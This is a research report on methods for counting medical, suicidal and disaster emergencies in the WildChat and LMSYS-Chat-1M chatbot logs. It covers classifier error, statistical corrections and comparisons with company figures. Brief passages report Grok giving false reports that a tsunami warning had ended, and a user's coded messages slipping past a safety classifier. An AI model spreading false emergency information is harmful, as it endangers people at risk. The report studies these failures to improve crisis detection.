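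*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's moderation service on about 5,000 real prompts from the LMSYS team's Vicuna demo. The service flagged only 11.7% of the prompts that human readers had labeled toxic, although 84.3% of its flags were correct. The test covered toxic content in general, so the detection rate for self-harm could be quite different.

These errors bias the count in opposite directions. If 10% of the 863 LMSYS conversations were real emergencies and the service had caught 40% of the real ones, the dataset would contain about 216. If half of the 863 were real and the service had caught the same share, it would contain about 1,080.

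### Studies that searched the text

There seems to be no published count of psychotic crises or urgent medical cases in either dataset. The closest study covers mental health more broadly. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, had a language model score 620,699 conversations from WildChat-4.8M. The model gave each conversation a score from 0 to 2 for how central mental health was, how clearly the user wanted help, how much clinical language appeared and how severe the distress was.

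A broad definition, which required only a peripheral mention of mental health, covered 30,394 conversations (4.90%). Changing only the definition, to require a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, cut the count by a factor of 23, to 1,317 (0.21%).

Even the narrow figure isn't a crisis rate. It would include a student who asks how to deal with exam nerves, and it could leave out someone who announces a suicide plan without asking for help. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises as a separate tier, but their results don't say how many conversations received the top score for distress. If the team used the filtered version of WildChat-4.8M, conversations with a self-harm flag were missing before the search began. (The abstract describes a study of adolescents, but WildChat doesn't record anyone's age.)

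*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, shows how to search WildChat without running the stronger models on every conversation. The team wanted English small talk in which ChatGPT's reply broke one of ten design rules. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, filtered the conversations first, and the stronger GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked what remained. Removing near-duplicates left 322 opening messages. This approach suits a test set, which needs good examples, but a count would miss every true case that the small model rejects, because the stronger models never see it.

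### From two million conversations to 11,000

Paruchuri and colleagues carried out the most detailed search for health conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which produced the HealthChat-11K dataset. They started with about two million conversations and used existing labels to discard those that were not in English or had been flagged as toxic. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to screen the rest in batches of 20 and remove material such as sexual content, academic essays, quiz questions and science unrelated to health. This left about 37,000 conversations.

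A stricter prompt with worked examples kept only conversations in which more than half of the user's messages were about health, leaving about 16,000. The team removed about 400 by hand, about 100 that closely resembled unwanted examples, and 2,000 duplicates. Gemini then labeled every user message, and the team dropped conversations in which more than half of the messages were off topic. The final dataset has 11,000 conversations and 25,000 user messages.

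The share of conversations about health depends on the filtering stage at which one counts them and the total one divides by. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about 777,000 English conversations and the filtered WildChat-1M has about 475,000, so roughly 1.2 million in total would have passed the language and toxicity filters.

| Stopping point | Conversations | Share of all 2 million | Share of 1.2 million English, unflagged |
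|---|---|---|---|
| After the general prompt | 37,000 | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| After the stricter prompt | 16,000 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Final dataset | 11,000 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The highest of these shares is more than five times the lowest. All of them are below the 4.1% that Mireshghallah and colleagues found for healthcare in WildChat, a category that could include homework.

To check the filtering, one author with public health expertise also decided whether to include each of 300 conversations. Precision was 0.85, so about 15% of the conversations that Gemini included should have been left out. The paper doesn't report sensitivity, the share of true health conversations that Gemini kept, although the team says it tried to err on the side of inclusion.

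Several of the team's rules are sensible for studying how people seek health information but would cause an emergency count to miss cases. Discarding flagged conversations removes many suicidal crises. The stricter prompt also rejects messages that promote dangerous acts, and a model might reject a message describing self-harm for that reason. The majority rule would drop a conversation in which a student sends six messages about an essay and then writes that her roommate has collapsed. The English-only rule excludes nearly half of WildChat's turns.

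Most of the remaining conversations are probably far from emergencies. General health, mental health, and diet and nutrition are among the most common specialties. About a tenth of the dataset falls into a category for other health requests, which includes questions about vaccines, AI in medicine, and the legality of treatments in different countries.

One of the team's message labels covers questions about urgency, such as "Is this an emergency?" The labels are public, so this one is a good place to look for examples. But it also includes non-emergencies, such as a question about whether a cut could quickly become infected. It can also miss real emergencies, because a woman whose husband has stopped breathing will ask what to do, not whether it is urgent.

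Multiplying a health share by a guessed emergency rate doesn't give a reliable count of emergencies, because the result depends on which set of conversations the rate is applied to. A rate of 1 in 100 would give 110 emergencies across the two datasets if applied to the final 11,000 conversations, but 370 if applied to the 37,000.

### How to run the search

A count of emergencies should begin with a broad search, even though it will return many irrelevant conversations, because later steps can remove those but can't recover cases the search missed. The search should cover every user message, not only the first.

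Keyword searching takes the least effort. A list might include "chest pain", "not breathing", "swallowed" and "overdose", along with slang such as "unalive", common misspellings and translations into at least Russian and Chinese. But keyword searching doesn't account for context. Paruchuri and colleagues give the example of a message that lists dizziness, a runny nose, being unable to breathe and boredom, which sounds more like a cold than an emergency.

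Embeddings can catch emergencies described in words that a keyword list lacks. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so researchers can retrieve the conversations most similar to known emergencies. They can also have a small language model read every conversation and keep those that might be emergencies.

Combining the results of several methods is best. Of the WildChat user messages that OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify flagged, both flagged only about a third. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one of the two had flagged and found that most were toxic.

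*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* describes a similar combination. The study selected conversations for closer labeling if their topic was health or mental health, or if they showed other signs of distress, including keywords for self-harm or crisis. All but 318 of the 23,575 selected conversations had a health topic. Those 318 are still worth having because they could include people who mentioned wanting to die while discussing something else.

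A stronger model should then apply the written definition of an emergency to everything the broad search returned. For medical cases, *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) provides a useful prompt with four labels: self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency referral. The third label, for urgent cases that can wait a day, should stop the model from labeling every worrying symptom an emergency. The prompt also puts a wish to be dead, without a plan or intent, under this label, so a count that includes the broad psychiatric tier has to add these cases back. The prompt is written as if every message came from a patient, so for WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M it needs extra labels for fiction, homework and tests of the model.

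*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has stricter coding rules for suicide. A message counts only if it explicitly states the user's own present or future suicidal desire, intent or plan. The rules exclude metaphors, past intentions and documents addressed to someone else, and the paper gives song lyrics about hanging as an example of what to reject. These rules would remove many false alarms, but they would also remove a mother's message about her suicidal son and a real farewell letter that a user has asked the chatbot to improve. Researchers who adopt the rules should have a person review such cases.

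Models differ in how well they apply a definition, so it makes sense to test a few. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had three models and four experts label the same 206 messages. GPT-4o-mini agreed most with the experts, so they used it to label the other 2,046. They also asked for a short explanation with each label, which can help a reviewer see whether the model mistook a story for a confession.

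Two people should separately read and label every conversation that the second model flags, and a third should settle disagreements. *Beyond Simulations* tested a mental health chatbot called Ash and was run by the company that makes it. Its reviewers agreed on 97% of the conversations. McBain and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 94%, but their kappa was only 0.65. Much of their agreement was on easy cases, because most of the conversations they read had nothing to do with mental health.

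Finally, reviewers should read a random sample of the conversations the search rejected, mixed with flagged ones so they don't know which were flagged.

### Why false alarms outnumber emergencies

Suppose a million conversations contain 500 emergencies, a prevalence of 0.05%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% finds 450 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,500 conversations, or about 1,000. Only 31% of the 1,450 flagged conversations are emergencies, even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

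The next table applies error rates from two of the studies to the same million conversations.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 99.9% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| OpenAI moderation, simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 210 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Verily filter, simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 495 | 8,000 | 6% |
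| Language model in *Beyond Simulations* | 100% | 99.2% | 500 | 8,400 | 6% |

Precision looked much better in the original studies because crises were more common. Half of Verily's simulated messages described a crisis. The company projected that its filter would have a precision of 72% at an assumed crisis rate of 2%. In *Beyond Simulations*, 1% of a random sample of conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the model was correct on 6 of the 11 conversations it flagged.

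Results on WildChat could easily be worse than those in the table. The harmless messages in Verily's simulated set were about topics like appointments, insurance and test results, so the test didn't measure how often the filters mistake a murder mystery or a role-play for a crisis. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged one of the 900 harmless messages, and a single error is a weak basis for predicting the number of false alarms in a million conversations.

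False alarms can also come in large batches because many WildChat conversations repeat the same text. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that removing conversations with frequently repeated text cut the English part of the later WildChat release from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. Reviewers should therefore group flagged conversations by opening text. If every conversation in a group is a copy of the same prompt, they need to judge that prompt only once.

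### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can estimate the true prevalence without reading every flagged conversation. The standard method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *q* the share of conversations that the classifier flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flagged share consists of the emergencies that it finds and the other conversations that it flags by mistake:

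*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

In the example, the classifier flagged 1,449.5 conversations per million, so *q* is 0.0014495. The numerator is 0.0014495 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.0004495, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.899. Dividing them gives 0.0005, the true prevalence of 0.05%.

The correction gives the true rate here because it uses the exact error rates. If the specificity were assumed to be 99.85% instead of 99.9%, the expected false alarms would be 15 per 10,000 conversations, more than the classifier flagged in total. The estimate would then be about −0.6 emergencies per 10,000 conversations, which is impossible. Assuming 99.95% would give an estimate of 10.6 per 10,000, more than double the true rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only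 from 5.0 to 5.6 per 10,000.

A small validation sample can't measure specificity this precisely. Among 600 conversations without an emergency, a specificity of 99.9% would produce 0.6 false alarms on average, and 99.85% would produce 0.9. Among 40,000 such conversations, the averages would be 40 and 60. Researchers could usually tell those apart, but few teams will read 40,000 conversations by hand.

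McBain and colleagues' results show the same problem with a much more common topic. They report a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% from a sample of 370 conversations. Putting these figures and the broad prevalence of 4.90% into the formula gives about −0.1%. WildChat may still contain conversations about mental health, because the specificity is a rounded estimate and a value of 95.5% would make the result positive.

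The validation sample also doesn't seem to match the full data. The published percentages are consistent with 34 correct flags, 17 false alarms and 5 misses, so the classifier flagged about 14% of the sample, compared with 4.90% of all conversations under the broad definition. Either the sample had an unusually high share of mental health conversations, or the team tested a looser cutoff than the one in the broad definition. Either way, the error rates may not apply to the 4.90%.

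For emergencies, it is usually better to have people read every conversation the classifier flags. At a minute each, 1,450 conversations take one reviewer about 24 hours. Once reviewers have removed the false alarms, the estimate no longer depends on the classifier's specificity, and dividing the 450 confirmed emergencies by its 90% sensitivity gives 500. Reviewers also make mistakes, but these affect the estimate less. If they wrongly accepted 5% of the 1,000 false alarms, the estimate would rise from 500 to about 556.

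### Estimating what the search missed

That calculation requires the search's sensitivity, which is hard to measure when emergencies are rare. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's labels. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the model had flagged all six. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be from about 54% to 100%. If there were 5 emergencies per 10,000 conversations, a team would have to read about 12,000 conversations to expect to find six.

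Reading a random sample of the conversations the search rejected is inefficient for the same reason. In the example, the classifier missed 50 emergencies among 998,550 unflagged conversations. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and if it contained one, the team would wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed about 1,000.

It helps to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the broad search returns 30,000 conversations, including 480 of the 500 emergencies, and the second model flags 1,000 of them, including 430 emergencies. The 29,000 conversations it rejected contain the other 50. If reviewers read 3,000 of these at random, they should find about five emergencies. Each conversation they read represents nearly ten rejected ones, so they would estimate close to 50 emergencies among the rejected conversations.

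The 970,000 conversations that the broad search did not return are a bigger problem. They contain only 20 emergencies, so another sample of 3,000 will almost certainly contain none. By a common rule of thumb, finding none in 3,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the search would have missed 970 emergencies, more than it found. A team that reports only that it checked 3,000 conversations and found no emergencies may give readers far too much confidence in the search.

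Lin and colleagues reduced their reading in a similar way. They labeled 720 prompts by hand and used them to choose a cutoff score for another classifier, below which they treated prompts as harmless. The cutoff missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts and reduced hand labeling by about 60%. About 7% of their data was toxic, so a sample of 720 was enough for a rough check. If 5 in 10,000 conversations were emergencies, a sample of 720 would probably contain none.

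Another check is to compare two searches that work differently. If a keyword search finds 200 confirmed emergencies and a language model finds 160 of them, the model's sensitivity is about 80%. If the model finds 400 emergencies altogether, the estimated total is 500. This assumes that the model finds emergencies the keywords miss as easily as those they catch. But both methods are good at finding people who say plainly what is wrong, so the estimated total will probably be too low. Testing a search on simulated crises can also overestimate its sensitivity, because most simulated crises are explicit.

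Some people in danger write in ways that almost no search would catch. One of Ash's users created a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors stood for the level of risk, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the company's safety classifier didn't trigger.

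## Looking for disasters by date and place

Searching a whole dataset works reasonably well for heart attacks and suicidal crises, because they happen almost everywhere every day. A disaster endangers many people in one place within hours, so a yearly average is a poor measure of it.

Suppose a million conversations collected over a year include 40 from people in danger from a disaster, and 36 of those come from one city during a two-day flood. The average rate is 0.4 per 10,000. But if the city sent 1,200 conversations on those two days, its rate during the flood was 300 per 10,000, compared with about 0.04 for all other conversations. The average depends mostly on whether the flood fell within the year of collection. Looking at conversations from the place and time of a known disaster is more informative.

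### Searching WildChat around an event

Before they search, researchers should finish compiling a list of disasters from a source unrelated to chatbots, such as official weather records or the international disaster database EM-DAT. For the original WildChat release, the list should cover April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024.

For each event, they then select conversations from the affected country or state, starting with the first official warning and ending several days after the danger peaked. WildChat's timestamps are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so an event's date in the data can differ from its local date. Fire reached the Hawaiian town of Lahaina on the afternoon of August 8, 2023, but a search limited to August 8 in UTC would end at 2 p.m. Hawaii time and miss the worst of the fire.

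The next step is to compare the selected conversations with those from the same place and the same days of the week over the previous month. Suppose conversations about dangerous weather in Hong Kong normally averaged one every two days, but there were six during a two-day storm. Chance alone would produce six or more in two days only about 6 times in 10,000. The comparison weeks must not include another disaster. Typhoon Saola struck Hong Kong a week before the record rainstorm of September 2023, so the comparison for the rainstorm should leave out the typhoon.

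If the total number of conversations drops sharply, people may have lost power or had no time to type, and fewer disaster messages would not mean that fewer people were in danger.

Finally, someone should read all the selected conversations. There are usually too few to need a classifier, and people in a disaster may not use the obvious words. For example, someone in a flood might ask "Can I drive through water up to the door handles?" without using the word "flood".

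Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M can't be matched to disasters by date and place, because Zheng and colleagues published neither. The text can sometimes supply a rough date. For example, a message about the fire in Lahaina must come from the last few weeks of collection. But nobody can tell how many conversations came from Hawaii in those weeks, so we can't estimate what share of them were about the fire.

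### Who is in danger

A disaster also produces many conversations from people who are safe. A student in Ohio might ask for an essay on the causes of the Maui fires, and a charity might want a fundraising email. Selecting by place removes most of these, but it also removes some real emergencies, such as a woman in Ohio writing about her father, who is trapped in Lahaina. A second search should therefore look for the names of the disaster and the affected places in conversations from anywhere.

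The right location doesn't show that a message is about an emergency either. Someone in Honolulu could ask about the fires from more than 100 kilometers away, and a hotel manager on Maui might want help with a letter to guests. It helps to sort the results into people in danger, people worried about someone in danger, people helping with the response, and everyone else. Only the first two groups count as emergencies, unless a helper describes a particular person who is in danger now.

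Even a desperate plea may not be genuine. Fake rescue requests confused rescuers after the January 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, according to the Korean news report *외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* (설, 2026). A plea in WildChat from those days could come from a survivor, someone inventing a post, or someone who wanted a real post translated.

### How many conversations to expect

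Before searching, researchers should estimate how many conversations the affected area would produce on an ordinary day. The fires on Maui, which killed about 100 people, show why. The original WildChat release averages about 2,700 conversations a day. About 21.6% of the data came from the United States, and Maui County has about 0.05% of the US population. If people on Maui used WildChat as much as other Americans, the expected number is

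2,700 × 0.216 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.3 conversations a day.

That is about one conversation every three days, on any subject, from the whole county. Lahaina had less than a tenth of the county's people, so about one a month would have come from the town. The fire also knocked out power and phone service there. WildChat's GPT-4 page was closed that August, so traffic may have been below average.

WildChat doesn't record the county, so the search would have to cover all of Hawaii. The state should supply about 2.5 conversations a day, so reading a week of them would take less than an hour.

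Hong Kong's rainstorm on September 7 and 8, 2023 affected far more people. It brought the city's heaviest hourly rain since records began in 1884 and flooded streets, shopping centers and a metro station. Hong Kong supplied 4.62% of WildChat's data, or about 124 conversations a day, more than 400 times the figure for Maui. But most of its 7.5 million people were safe indoors. If 1 in 1,000 was in danger, and those people used WildChat as much as usual, the expected number of conversations from people in danger would be about 0.25 out of roughly 250 over the two days.

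| Event | Area | Share of country's population | Expected conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maui fires, August 2023 | Maui County | 0.05% | 0.3 |
| Noto earthquake, January 2024 | Ishikawa Prefecture | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Hurricane Idalia, August 2023 | Florida | 6.7% | 39 |
| Rainstorm, September 2023 | Hong Kong | All | 124 |

These figures cover conversations on every subject. They are calculated from the country shares that Zhao and colleagues published and approximate populations, on the assumption that people throughout a country used WildChat equally. Hong Kong supplied about 40 times as much data per resident as Japan, so its figure may be too high. ChatGPT's absence from Hong Kong could explain part of the difference, as could VPN connections from mainland China.

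People in danger might also use a chatbot more than usual, or much less. In August 2023, WildChat's GPT-3.5 had training data only up to September 2021 and no access to live information, so it couldn't tell anyone which roads were open, though it could explain how to treat a burn.

### What an empty result means

If a search finds no emergencies, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how common they could be. With no cases in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/*n*.

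The rule estimates the highest true rate *p* at which finding no cases in *n* trials would still have at least a 5% chance. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of conversations from the affected place and time, not the million in the dataset. If none of the 250 conversations from Hong Kong described an emergency, the upper limit would be 3/250, or 120 per 10,000. Finding none would therefore be compatible with a rate 24 times the 5 per 10,000 used in earlier examples.

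Even that limit is too low, because the conversations are not independent. If the 250 conversations came from 50 people, and each person was either in danger or safe throughout, *n* should be 50 and the limit would be 6% of people.

An empty result for Maui provides almost no information, because all of Hawaii would supply only about five conversations in two days. That is too few for the approximation to work well, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives an upper limit of 45%.

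By the same rule, finding no conversations is compatible with an expected count of up to about three. People in Maui County would normally send about 0.6 of WildChat's conversations in two days. Even if the fires had led them to send five times that many about their own danger, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in WildChat.

Combining events lowers the limit, but slowly. Researchers would need 6,000 independent conversations without an emergency to bring it down to 5 per 10,000. At the expected rates, collecting that many would take 48 days of storms across Hong Kong or about 55 years of fires on Maui. The result would also apply only to people who used WildChat.

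### Chatbots in recent disasters

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that more people use chatbots during disasters than WildChat could reveal, although chatbots still seem to be a minor source of information. Chatbot companies don't seem to have published figures on this, and researchers don't seem to have published a search of WildChat around a disaster.

The clearest case of people at risk consulting a chatbot is the Pacific tsunami alert of July 29, 2025. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that some people turned to chatbots as the alert spread. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, repeatedly gave users false reports that Hawaii's warning had ended. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes the same error. Neither article gives the number of people who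 asked. WildChat would miss this kind of use because the people asking were already on X and wanted live news.

Few people seem to turn to a chatbot first for breaking news. St. Aubin (2026), in *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, reports a survey of 3,560 US adults in December 2025. When news broke, 1% said they usually went first to a chatbot, compared with 28% for search engines and 19% for social media. Among adults under 30, the share for chatbots was 2%. Breaking news includes elections and celebrity deaths, so people might behave differently when a fire is approaching. The question also didn't count people who check a chatbot second or read an AI summary at the top of their search results.

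Occasional use is more common. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults that February, and 13% said they used chatbots to get news. Pew also reported that about half of US adults used chatbots at all, up from a third in 2024. Both figures make it likely that more people would consult a chatbot in a disaster now than in 2023.

During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, people had many sources of information besides chatbots. In one week, more than 2.5 million people used Watch Duty, a free app that maps fires and evacuation orders (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions*). In a survey of about 30 Los Angeles County residents for *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), the most common sources of wildfire information were social media (80%), news media (77%) and government websites (43%). Many people could still have used chatbots.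 If 1% of Watch Duty's users had also asked one about the fires, that would be at least 25,000 people. But at the original release's average volume, WildChat would receive only about 17 conversations a day from the whole county.

The later WildChat release covers the dates of those fires, so researchers could search it for conversations about them, but a handful of matches would be weak evidence of how many people asked ChatGPT about them.

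Several recent reports describe people using AI to help others in disasters. After an earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, in July 2026, a woman at an evacuation center used generative AI to build an online information board with the locations of open shops and food stations. More than 160,000 people had used it by early August, according to Jiji Press' *Generative AI Aiding Quake Relief in Kumamoto* (2026), but a log of her conversations would show only one person building a website. When Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, a local emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a warning graphic that turned out to be inaccurate. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that experts think such use is already widespread in state and local disaster agencies. A search by date and place would find conversations like these, but most would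 be classed as coming from helpers.

War creates similar problems for a search. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed 89 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network that provides food, medical aid and other relief. The fighting there began in April 2023, within WildChat's first weeks. Forty-nine of the volunteers had used generative AI in their relief work, often for project proposals and reports. Volunteers recruited one another for the survey, so we can't tell from it how common such use is across the network, let alone among other civilians.

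People in the greatest danger may be missing from any chatbot's logs because they can't safely carry a phone or don't have a stable connection. One of the volunteers interviewed said a chatbot would be the quickest help if someone had a seizure during fighting and no doctor was within safe reach. But another, who worked on the front lines, left his phone behind or hid it because armed men searched phones and could detain or kill people over what they found. Only 45% of those surveyed had a sufficiently stable internet connection.

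A survey after a disaster could reach people who were offline at the time. *Exposure to disaster information on social media* surveyed 1,318 people in four southeastern US states about how often they had used various social media platforms for information about Hurricane Helene or Milton. It also asked 748 people a similar question after the Los Angeles fires. Adding chatbots to the list of platforms, and asking whether the person was in danger at the time, would give a much better estimate than WildChat can.

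## Comparing the counts with production traffic

Only the companies that run chatbots can count emergencies in production traffic. A few have published estimates, but it is difficult to check a count from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M against them. Most of the estimates cover health or emotional support in general, and the few that cover crises come from a classifier that outsiders can't examine.

### What OpenAI has published about crises

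The most relevant figures are in OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes changes to how ChatGPT handles distress.

| Signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crisis | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
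| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it is close to the narrow tier of psychiatric emergencies. The message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs, so it is closer to the broad tier. This difference may partly explain why the share of users is only three times the share of messages for suicide, but seven times for psychosis or mania. People with suicidal thoughts may also write more messages about them.

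ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the rates imply about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. These two numbers can't be added together because some users show signs of more than one problem. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology, notes in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that a small percentage of users can be a large number of people.

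OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that small differences in method can greatly change the measured rates of such rare events. It also says it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people.

OpenAI reports signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 ordinary messages would produce that share even if there were no real cases. In its post, OpenAI gives no error rates for the classifier and doesn't say whether it subtracted false positives. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether users were in crisis.

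OpenAI's test results can't fill this gap, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were already handling badly. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of ChatGPT's default model replied acceptably in 27% of the tests on delusions, psychosis and mania. Multiplying the remaining 73% by the number of real users with such symptoms would greatly exaggerate the harm.

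OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer crisis rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a higher count of weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new rates. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. If OpenAI also used these notes to count crises, a message that looked harmless in 2025 might be counted as a crisis in 2026, and the rate would rise even if users hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

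### What companies have published about health and emotional support

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care. One in four users sends such a message each week, and more than 40 million people do so each day. This category includes messages comparing insurance plans. In one real emergency the report describes, a woman in San Francisco asked about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost her vision, and learned that this could be a sign of a stroke. The report doesn't give the number of messages about such emergencies.

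OpenAI also publishes regular statistics on what people use ChatGPT for. The October 2026 edition of *Signals individual data*, which covers messages up to September 2026, has no crisis figures and no separate figure for health. OpenAI's guide to an earlier edition lists health and self-care under "practical guidance", along with tutoring, how-to advice and brainstorming.

Microsoft's figures describe the mix of health conversations, not how common they are. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Questions about symptoms made up 10.9% and emotional wellbeing 3.9%. There is no category for urgent cases, so a heart attack could fall under symptoms or, if the user asked in general terms, under health information (40.7%). About one in seven conversations about symptoms concerned someone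 who depended on the user, such as a child or an aging parent, so a count limited to users' own symptoms would miss these.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classifies 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective", meaning that people sought relationship advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional reasons. The team started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed those that mainly asked for written content such as stories, and found 131,484 affective ones. The study reports that Claude often pushed back when people in counseling conversations expressed an intention to hurt themselves, but doesn't include a count of these people.

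A later analysis, University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, reports that about 6% of one million Claude conversations sought personal advice. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, or about 1.6% of all conversations. Personal advice is a different category that includes questions such as whether to accept a job offer, so the increase from 2.9% to 6% doesn't show that emotional use doubled.

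According to UNU, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 2.9%, which is a share of conversations rather than messages, and neither figure measures how often users are in crisis.

### Two rates of 0.05%

Zhao and colleagues report a self-harm rate of 0.05% for WildChat, and OpenAI reports the same percentage for ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures measure different things, so their match isn't evidence that people brought suicidal crises to WildChat about as often as they bring them to ChatGPT.

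The two figures may have different denominators. WildChat's is probably a share of turns in which OpenAI's moderation service flagged either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's is a share of messages, and the company doesn't say whether those include ChatGPT's replies. If a fifth of the flagged turns in WildChat were flagged only for the reply, the rate for user messages would be 0.04%.

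The definitions differ more clearly. The moderation service flags text about anyone's self-harm, while OpenAI's newer figure is meant to capture signs, including hints, that the user may be suicidal. A short story about a girl who cuts herself might therefore count in WildChat but not in OpenAI's figure. The reverse might happen with a man who writes that his family won't have to worry about him much longer.

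Two classifiers can also flag the same share of messages even when the true rates differ widely. The true rate equals the flagged share multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity. The error rates below are invented, because nobody has published the real ones for either source.

| Source | Flagged | Precision | Sensitivity | True rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.05% | 60% | 75% | 4 |
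| WildChat, if most flags are false alarms | 0.05% | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| WildChat, if the service misses most crises | 0.05% | 60% | 30% | 10 |

WildChat's true rate could be a quarter of ChatGPT's or two and a half times as high, and both classifiers would still report 0.05%.

WildChat's figure also covers an earlier period, April 2023 to May 2024, while OpenAI published its own in late 2025. If suicidal messages became more common between those periods, as mental health conversations did in the donated ChatGPT histories, equal rates would mean that suicidal messages were more common in WildChat than in ChatGPT at the time.

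A match of this kind is also easy to find by chance. OpenAI's post contains six rates between 0.01% and 0.15%. WildChat's self-harm rate could be 0.05% of turns or anything from about 0.03% to 0.13% of conversations, so someone looking for agreement could choose from many pairs.

Even if the message rates did match, that wouldn't show that the user rates match. WildChat's roughly 1,300 flagged turns would represent 0.6% of IP addresses over the 13 months if each came from a different address, but only 0.05% if they all came from 100 heavy users. Neither figure is comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which covers a single week.

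### From 0.6% to 5%

Much of the gap in the second comparison comes from how the two teams counted. The public datasets seem to have far too few health conversations, the opposite of the first comparison. Paruchuri and colleagues began with about two million conversations and ended with 11,000 in HealthChat-11K, or 0.55%. OpenAI's figure of 5% is nine times as high.

The first correction accounts for filtering by dividing by the 1.2 million English, unflagged conversations that the team searched, which gives 0.9%. This assumes that health was as common a topic in the discarded conversations as in the others.

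The definition accounts for more of the gap. The first health screen kept 37,000 conversations, and later steps removed 26,000 of them. Some were duplicates or had little to do with health. Others probably contained a health question among messages about something else, and OpenAI would count those conversations. The split isn't known, but if half of the 26,000 belong in the count, the total is 24,000 conversations, or 2.0%.

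The first screen also removed academic essays and quiz questions, some of which OpenAI may count as health care. Research and academic support made up 11.6% of the Copilot health conversations studied by Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Adding enough of these conversations to match that proportion here raises the share to 2.3%.

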